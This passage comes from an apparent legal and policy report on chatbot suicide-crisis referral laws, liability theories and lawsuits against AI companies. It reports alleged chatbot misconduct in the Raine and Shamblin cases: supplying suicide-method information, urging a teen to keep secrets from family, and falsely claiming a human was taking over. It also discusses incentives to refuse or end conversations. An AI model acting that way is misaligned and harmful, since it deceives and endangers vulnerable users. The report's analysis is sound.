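The table compares the laws that set out referral duties in the most detail. The entries for Oregon and Washington come from *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

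| Law | In force | What it requires besides a basic referral | What the operator must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Nothing about referrals |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts | Its protocol, and a yearly count of referrals from July 2027 |
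| California, Adam's Law (under-18s) | Crisis duties from 1 July 2027 | A parental alert or direct access to a crisis line when a threat is credible and imminent | A child safety policy |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | A link to 988, and further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts | Its protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Detection that includes eating disorders, and measures against content describing how to self-harm | Its protocol and the previous year's count of referrals |

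Colorado and Georgia also require operators to escalate when the signs are severe or repeated. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their protocols to users who may harm others, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Oregon's law doesn't define the "additional intervention" it requires, as Gluck points out. The term could mean anything from a second message to a phone call from staff. Showing the same number again would probably achieve little, as the ResourceBot study suggests.

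#### No federal equivalent

Congress hasn't created a similar duty. Levy reported in late October that it was doing little to regulate AI, and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed national rules on children's safety in the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for imposing the same parental arrangement on every household (Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026).

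State legislators have been much busier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes how companies are trying to influence the definitions in these laws so that some of their key products are exempt. The definitions matter because a suicidal user may confide in a homework assistant as readily as in a companion app.

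### Rules outside the United States

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to refer a suicidal user to crisis services. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and it bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot could comply with both rules while refusing to discuss suicide and giving no crisis line number.

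The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers search services and services where users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends in its code of practice that large general search services show crisis information when people search for suicide-related terms. This measure could apply to a chatbot that searches the web if the chatbot is large enough. A companion app that only generates its own replies was harder to fit into the Act.

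In Australia, industry codes that took effect for AI companions in March 2026 aim to keep children away from sexual, suicide and self-harm material. Restricting what a chatbot may show is different from requiring it to offer help. An operator could try to comply by blocking all discussion of suicide and self-harm, which would leave a child who needed to talk about it worse off.

China's internet regulator published much more demanding draft rules in December 2025. If a user explicitly spoke of attempting suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. If ChatGPT had to do this for 1.8 million people a week, and each conversation took half an hour, the conversations would take 900,000 hours a week. That would require 36,000 full-time staff, each spending 25 hours a week in conversation. Drafts often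 change, so a company entering the Chinese market should check the text in force.

### Where the rules conflict

#### Detecting distress and protecting health data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a similar form in the UK, companies need a special justification to process information about someone's health. This usually includes messages about suicidal thoughts. One justification is the user's explicit consent. Another is protecting someone's life, but it applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it fits an unconscious patient better than a user who is still typing. It might justify an emergency call after the user stops responding, but it is a weak basis for scanning everyone's conversations.

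UK law adds an exception for safeguarding children and adults at risk, so operators may find detection easier to justify there. Elsewhere, they should probably ask users at sign-up for explicit consent to detection, and for separate consent to alert other people.

Washington State law contains a similar conflict. From January 2027 operators there must detect suicidal thoughts, but the state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 generally requires separate consent before a company shares health data. An on-screen referral doesn't share any data, but a message to Ruth's brother or a summary for a counsellor would, so the operator needs to settle the question of consent before the crisis.

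#### Who counts as a child

Adam's Law protects everyone under 18, while Oregon lets operators offer a youth line to people under 25. The GDPR lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, and countries can lower that age to 13. Germany keeps it at 16, and the UK uses 13. The GDPR's preamble adds that parental consent should not be necessary for counselling offered directly to a child. This clearly helps a children's crisis line, but a general-purpose chatbot would have more trouble relying on it.

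Rather than just an "adult or child" label, a global product therefore needs the user's age range and country, and it should collect no more detail than that.

#### Who may give care

California's AB 489 prohibits companies from implying that a licensed health professional is behind an AI system's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

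Giving someone a crisis line's number or asking whether they are thinking about suicide is probably not treatment under any of these laws. Scoring a clinical questionnaire or running a course of therapy is more likely to count as treatment. However, Oregon's requirement to base further intervention on clinical best practices encourages more clinical replies. Operators can reconcile the two by having clinicians design the replies and having the chatbot make clear that it is an AI and leave the full assessment to a counsellor.

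Licensing laws may also limit what an operator's clinicians can do when they phone users. US states generally require clinicians to hold a licence where the patient is, so a psychologist in Ohio may not be allowed to treat a user in Texas, though she can still help him reach 988. A company that plans to phone users should decide which of its staff may do more than help them reach 988, and in which states.

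### One message in California and Germany

Suppose that in the autumn of 2027, 15-year-old Mia tells a companion chatbot at midnight that she is going to kill herself tonight. Her account is linked to her mother's.

| Step | If Mia is in California | If Mia is in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger | The operator needs a crisis protocol before it can offer the chatbot | The operator needs a justification for processing health data. If it relies on consent, a parent has to give or authorise it |
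| Referring her | The operator must refer her to a crisis service | The AI Act doesn't require a referral. Krisenchat would be a suitable service |
| Responding to an imminent threat | The operator must alert her mother, if that is safe, or give Mia direct access to a crisis line | Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires an alert. The exception for protecting life may permit one if Mia can't legally consent |
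| Keeping the conversation | After a parental alert, the operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years | The operator may keep them only as long as necessary |

The operator can't use California's law to justify keeping the German conversation for three years. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is grounds for processing data only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law. The operator therefore needs separate retention rules for California and Germany.

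A button that connects Mia to a local crisis line is the simplest response in both countries because nobody else learns what she wrote. In California, the operator also avoids the record-keeping duty that comes with a parental alert. Companies therefore have a reason to choose the button even when her mother is the person most likely to keep her safe. If Mia ignores the button, nobody else will know she is in danger. An operator that cares what happens to her should offer the button at once and then consider whether telling her mother would be safe.

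### Why legislators started with a number

Supporters of SB 243 argued that companion chatbots had few meaningful safeguards, even though some users had become dependent on them or been encouraged to harm themselves. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as filling this regulatory gap.

New York's law requires a chatbot only to tell the user whom to contact. Assemblymember Alex Bores compared this duty with mandatory reporting, which obliges people in certain jobs to report some dangers, according to WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). The comparison is loose, because a mandatory reporter, such as a teacher who suspects abuse, has to contact the authorities. The chatbot's weaker duty has advantages, since it doesn't require the user's name or address and can't send police to the wrong home.

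Showing a crisis line number also takes little work, and an investigator can check for it by typing a message and reading the reply. DistressBench showed that some chatbots still fail to provide one, and a legal minimum gives companies a reason to fix such failures.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often chatbots detected suicidal thoughts, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Child psychiatrists supported that version and technology trade groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires no audits, and it requires a count of referrals instead of detections. Adam's Law does require audits for products that allow children, but operators have until 2029 to complete the first one, and those with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

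### What a count of referrals will miss

In the earlier example, a product shows a referral to 10,000 people, of whom 200 talk to a counsellor. Its yearly report to California would give the number of referrals but not the number of conversations, so it would be the same if nobody had called.

A better detection system could make an operator look worse. The classifier described earlier flagged 1,500 people who were at risk and 6,500 who were not. If each flag led to one referral, the operator would report 8,000 referrals. If engineers halved the false alarms without missing anyone, the figure would fall to 4,750, and a reader might conclude that the company was helping fewer people. The law also requires operators to count notifications rather than people, so someone who sees ten banners adds ten to the total.

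Counting detections as well as referrals would have shown how often the product detected a risk but did not refer the user. Neither count includes users whose risk the product never detected.

The penalties also encourage companies to show too many referrals, because an operator can be fined for missing a suicidal user but not for showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it. Needless referrals may add to the load on crisis lines, and these laws don't make AI companies pay for the extra counsellors. New York puts fines into suicide prevention, but it collects that money only when companies break the law.

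Operators could also comply with Oregon's law in a way that harms users elsewhere. The law requires a link to 988, and a company that adds 988 to every reply worldwide would repeat the mistake Hart found when he tested chatbots in London.

Regulators could improve the reports without requiring a warm handoff. They could ask for a count at each stage from referral to conversation and test products themselves.

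Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 under which the office would judge some protections for children partly by how well they work and how thoroughly the company tests them, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Those factors concern sexual content and emotional dependence, but a regulator could judge crisis referrals the same way. An operator would then have to show that its link opens, its number works where the user is, and someone answers.

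## Who is liable when a handoff fails

As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have decided whether an AI company is liable when a crisis referral comes too late, fails to connect the user to help, or is never made. The best-known case settled, and the largest group of cases has not reached trial. Anyone building a handoff therefore has to reason from older law, which courts developed mostly for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers.

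### What each party controls

A court would probably first ask who controlled the part of the handoff that failed. The start and end points in this table are arguable because courts have not yet ruled on them in a chatbot case.

| Party | What it controls | When its responsibility might begin | When it might end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model recognises distress and replies | When it supplies a model that people will foreseeably confide in | When a deployer removes its safeguards, though not for faults in the model itself |
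| Deployer | The screen, the user's location, the choice of service and any staff | When it offers the product to the user | When another service has taken over |
| Helpline directory | Whether its listings are accurate | When it supplies a listing for people in crisis | When it sends a correction that the deployer ignores |
| Crisis line | Whether anyone answers, and how counsellors respond | When a counsellor replies, or earlier if the line has agreed to accept a transfer | When the contact ends safely or another service takes over |
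| Human reviewer | Whether an alert goes out | When they open the flagged conversation | When they have made a careful decision or passed the case on |
| Chosen contact | Whether to check on the user | Usually never, unless they already have a duty of care, as a parent does | Not applicable |

In a cold handoff nobody takes over, so the deployer stays responsible for whatever the chatbot writes after showing the number.

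Several parties can be at fault for the same failure. Suppose Ruth's chatbot shows her a number that stopped working three weeks ago. The directory's operator may be at fault if it knew and did nothing, the deployer if it was using an old copy of the data, or the developer if the model made the number up. The deployer can't show which of these happened unless it recorded what Ruth saw and where the number came from.

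Families will rarely sue a reviewer personally, because employers are usually liable for their staff's mistakes. US federal law also protects a non-profit's unpaid volunteers from most claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not protect the non-profit itself. This matters for crisis lines, especially if they launch their own chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a health charity that shut down its eating-disorder chatbot after it gave harmful dieting tips. The charity had a deployer's responsibilities because it had deployed the chatbot.

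### The legal theories

#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a family has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused harm as a result. The duty is the first obstacle, because US law doesn't generally require strangers to rescue one another.

The closest precedent on referrals favours the companies. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a mental health professional. They were not licensed therapists, and the court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. An AI company could argue the same about a general-purpose chatbot. A family could reply that a company selling a product to hundreds of millions of people is not comparable to a pastor, and that the chatbot did active harm as well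 as failing to refer. The second argument is probably stronger, because it is easier to win a claim that the chatbot helped a user write a suicide note than a claim that it should have mentioned 988.

Under a theory called negligence per se, families can avoid part of the argument over duty if the company broke a law meant to protect people like the user. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the early suits against OpenAI rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A missing referral is hard to call a violation of that ban, but much easier to call a violation of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law. SB 243 lets injured people sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, but it took effect in 2026, too late to cover the deaths in those four suits.

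#### A duty taken on by starting to help

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. If they then act carelessly, they may be liable when their carelessness increases the danger or when the person they were helping relied on them and came to harm.

This theory is weak in a cold handoff, because giving a user only a phone number promises very little. It applies much better to the false message Zane Shamblin allegedly received that a human was taking over, because a user could rely on that message. It could also apply to parental alerts. Parents who link their account to their child's may watch the child less closely because they expect to hear if something is wrong. If the alert never arrives, as happened in Common Sense Media's tests, they could argue that they relied on it.

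#### A therapist's duty to protect

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspan*, a California appeals court declined to extend this duty to warning the parents of a suicidal patient. Therapists can still be liable for treating a suicidal patient badly, but the court did not require even them to send the kind of third-party alert some people now want from chatbots.

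An AI company has a less direct relationship with the patient than a therapist does. The argument for liability is stronger for a product like Sona, whose own clinicians phone and assess users, because that looks much more like a clinical relationship.

Courts may first address liability for failed handoffs in cases about violence. Seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities, and that ChatGPT did not direct her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026). In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a court finds a duty to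 report a flagged user who threatens others, families will ask courts to extend it to users who threaten to harm themselves, though *Bellah* suggests that courts wouldn't do so automatically.

#### Defective design and failure to warn

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, courts consider whether a safer design was feasible. A family could point out that a crisis button that stays on screen costs very little and that Gemini already has one.

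Strict liability applies to products, not services, so it can apply to a chatbot only if the chatbot is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families suing the company reply that they are challenging design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

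Manufacturers must also warn people about the dangers they know their products pose. Giving someone a crisis line's number doesn't meet this duty, because the person learns nothing about the product from it. A relevant warning would be "I can't contact anyone for you" or "my safeguards can become less reliable in a long chat". OpenAI disclosed the second problem in an August 2025 blog post, which makes it hard for the company to deny knowing about it after that date, but few people in a crisis will have read the post.

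#### Misrepresentation

A company can also be liable for false statements about its product. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was allegedly harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the alleged harms include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, and that the suits emphasise what OpenAI told parents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

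State consumer protection suits could affect referrals even if every family that sues loses, because states usually don't have to show that a misleading claim caused a particular death. A company that advertises "we connect people in crisis with help" when it only displays a phone number is taking an avoidable risk.

#### Suicide as the person's own act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Brian Downing, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, writes that courts tend to blame only the person who died, even where someone urged them to do it or a gun's design made it easier. The usual exceptions cover defendants who had a special duty to prevent the suicide, such as hospitals and jails, and those whose conduct caused the mental state that led to it. This is one reason the plaintiffs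 suing OpenAI emphasize dependence and delusion so heavily, as they are trying to show that ChatGPT helped cause the crisis and didn't merely respond badly to it.

Even without the traditional rule, a family has to show that a better handoff would probably have made a difference. The evidence on uptake makes this hard when the complaint is only about wording. On the cautious count, Koko's barrier-reduction message raised the share of people who tried a service from 16.1% to 20.5%. So among people who would not act on a plain list of services, the message would have led roughly one in 19 to try one. A court usually requires a probability above 50%. Evidence about the individual user could overcome this, for instance if the user had written "I'd call if I knew what to say" and the chatbot ignored it. The family's case is stronger still if the user asked for a human and was told that one was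 coming.

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as publishers of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to this protection because its own system writes the replies.

A referral can contain both information the company helped create and information from third parties. If the model invents a crisis line's number, Section 230 probably won't protect the company, because it helped create the false information. If the product accurately displays an incorrect listing from an independent directory, Section 230 is a more plausible defence. It would not cover the deployer's own mistakes, such as requesting listings for the wrong country.

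### What the cases say about referrals

#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims.

The family's complaint, as LexisNexis quotes it, alleges that ChatGPT gave the user information about suicide methods while "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources", so the family does not claim that it never referred him. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT also drew him away from people who could have helped. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the matter between them.

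The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have done better, because its systems were able to flag conversations for human review, redirect users to safety resources and end a chat, and already blocked requests for copyrighted text. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced a rule of outright refusal in May 2024 with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint also alleges that the model scored 100% on a self-harm test with single prompts and 73.5% on one with several turns.

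OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. OpenAI says in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it people around him had ignored his repeated attempts to reach out (Claims Journal, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also invokes Section 230 (IBTimes UK, *Adam Raine*).

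OpenAI can use the figure of 100 referrals to show that ChatGPT kept pointing towards help, while the family can use it to show that ChatGPT detected the danger 100 times and carried on. The number alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what else each reply contained.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers stressed that Character.AI had few, if any, ways to notify an adult about his conversations.

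Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and compared the case with a failed suit over an Ozzy Osbourne song. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the product liability and wrongful death claims proceed. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that she was not prepared to rule that the output was protected speech. She also kept Google in the case over its alleged role in developing Character.AI, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). A company that contributes technology can therefore face a trial over a chatbot that another company runs.

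The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, and no jury considered whether Character.AI should have told an adult. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the litigation (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

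#### The coordinated suits against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who say ChatGPT fed their delusions. Shamblin's family makes the most specific allegation about a handoff, which is that ChatGPT sent a false message saying a human was taking over.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve cases, including *Raine* and the November suits. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI and Microsoft are both defendants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The judge has organised the families' legal team, but no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service appears to have been published.

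Plaintiffs in newer lawsuits argue that AI companies should do more than give suicidal users a crisis line's phone number. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a parent sued the company in June 2026 for not doing enough to prevent their child's suicide. In October the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleged that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son asked whether he should kill himself. A court that accepted this claim would have to decide what an American company should do for a teenager in Lebanon when it may not have his address or an arrangement with local dispatchers.

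A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it for the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision was procedural, but it means state and federal courts could reach different conclusions about the same product. Edelson PC (2026) notes that people have also filed suits involving Gemini and Claude.

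### How contracts move the risk

OpenAI's first contractual defence in *Raine* is that the teenager broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company also relies on a clause limiting its liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and, according to PC Gamer, said it was amazing that the company would blame a teenager for breaking its terms.

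These defences have weaknesses. Minors can usually cancel contracts they have signed, and US courts generally don't let a manufacturer use its terms to escape strict liability for injuries. OpenAI also can't comfortably treat every conversation with a suicidal user as misuse, because it wants these users to keep talking to ChatGPT so that it can refer them to help. But a company can reasonably prohibit users from asking for help with a suicide method.

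Contracts between companies can't stop a family from suing everyone involved, but they can determine who ultimately pays. The main tool is an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Typically, a developer wants the deployer to be responsible for its own app, and a deployer wants the developer to be responsible for the model.

Without an indemnity, the deployer may have to pay the other parties' share of the damages as well as its own. Above the Law (2025) discusses a similar problem with driverless cars, where the manufacturer could hardly recover money from a component's maker without evidence that the component was defective. A deployer whose model gave a harmful reply would face the same difficulty, because it can't easily inspect how the developer trained the model. An indemnity from a small deployer is also worth little to the developer unless the deployer has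 insurance.

The Brazilian meditation app with its server in Virginia might give a user in São Paulo an American crisis number. The deployer should bear the loss if the app never passed the user's country to the model, and the developer should bear it if the app did but the model failed to use it. Their contract should therefore specify who supplies the country, who chooses the crisis service and who tests the result.

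A deployer's contract with a directory should cover how often the directory checks its listings, how fast it reports changes, and how soon the deployer has to apply them. A contract with a crisis line should say that the counsellor takes over with their first reply. Before that, the AI company is responsible for the user, and afterwards the crisis line is responsible for its counsellors. A company worth billions shouldn't ask a charity to indemnify it, because one large claim could close the crisis line.

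### Whether liability improves referrals

Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Yeh, a law student there, argued in April 2026 that the threat of lawsuits makes chatbots worse for distressed people (*Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*). Since no company can prevent every suicide, Miers and Yeh expect companies to protect themselves by pushing 988 even when nobody has mentioned suicide, or by ending the conversation. Either response can shame or frustrate people who wanted to talk. They add that companies will avoid improving detection if doing so could expose them to more claims.

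Companies have an incentive to refer users too often. In the earlier example, which weighed the good and harm to users, a banner was worth showing when the chance of real danger was above about 1%. If a company considers only its own costs, and a needless banner costs it one cent in lost use while a missed case costs it $1,000 in expected legal bills, its threshold falls to 0.001%, a thousand times lower. The amounts are invented, but the gap is plausible because users and crisis lines bear most of the burden of needless referrals.

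OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, that ChatGPT directed the user to seek help more than 100 times, fits this prediction. If referrals help a company in court, its lawyers will want its next product to make more of them.

The danger that companies will end conversations is just as serious. In the Raine complaint, OpenAI's decision to keep talking to suicidal users is part of the alleged defect. A broad win for the plaintiffs on that point would push companies back towards refusing to engage, even though continuing the conversation is usually the better default. Downing also expects companies to end more conversations. A court could avoid this by judging the decision to keep talking separately from what the chatbot then wrote. The allegations about methods and secrecy don't depend on the claim that ChatGPT should have stopped responding.

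Others fear that lawsuits will affect people who were never at risk. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns that successful suits would mean treating every adult as if they were on suicide watch. Techdirt (2025) argues that liability pushes companies to monitor private conversations and report users to the police. The Tumbler Ridge and Habib complaints already fault OpenAI for not contacting the authorities.

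Liability may also discourage warm handoffs. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that she would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation. A company that offers this takes on duties it could avoid by showing a crisis line's number, so a cautious lawyer may recommend showing the number instead.

But Miers and Yeh overstate how easily companies become liable. They write that liability attaches to any conversation later linked to harm, but a family has to prove a defect or carelessness, and then prove that it caused the harm. No family has yet done so at trial. Their evidence that chatbots help is also thin. It includes a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom credited the app with helping them avoid suicide. That is encouraging, but the study can't show what would have happened without the app, or whether a company with legal immunity would have built a safer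 one.

The opposing view is that companies won't invest in safety unless they have to. According to the introduction to Frances's interview with Ursula Whiteside in Psychiatric Times (2025), a safer chatbot would be less engaging and less profitable, so OpenAI would rather fight the occasional lawsuit than build one. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts. The timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability only discourages improvements, though it doesn't prove that the suit caused these changes.

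Lawsuits are an unreliable form of pressure, though. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned of her conversations only because her best friend looked at her laptop months later, and they chose not to sue. A company is sued over a failure only when a family finds the chat, has the strength to bring a case and can find a lawyer.

#### A safe harbour for tested protocols

Miers and Yeh suggest that legislators consider liability shields like Section 230 to encourage investment. An unconditional shield would remove companies' reason to refer users bluntly, but would also give them less reason to refer users well. A safe harbour protects only companies that meet set conditions. Ohio has used one for data breaches since 2018, giving companies a defence against some claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity standard.

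For crisis referrals, the conditions might be that the company:

- tests its whole product, including long conversations and users in other countries;
- has outsiders repeat the tests whenever it changes the model;
- publishes how many people see a referral and how many reach a counsellor;
- fixes known failures by a deadline.

The protection should cover honest mistakes, such as asking a question first when giving a crisis line number immediately would have been better. It should not cover help with methods of self-harm, false claims that a human is coming, or failures the company knew about and ignored. A court could treat passing the tests as strong evidence of reasonable care instead of a complete defence, so the company could still be held liable in cases the tests missed.

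California law currently offers nothing this strong. SB 243 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so an operator can comply with it fully and still lose a negligence case.

The main obstacle is that crisis referrals have no equivalent of the established cybersecurity standards Ohio could point to. VERA-MH is a candidate, but it isn't accurate enough to certify a product. If legislators gave immunity for a good score on such a test, companies would train their chatbots to pass it. It would be safer to start by protecting companies that share their results and let researchers follow what happens after the referral, since that evidence limits how good any standard can be.
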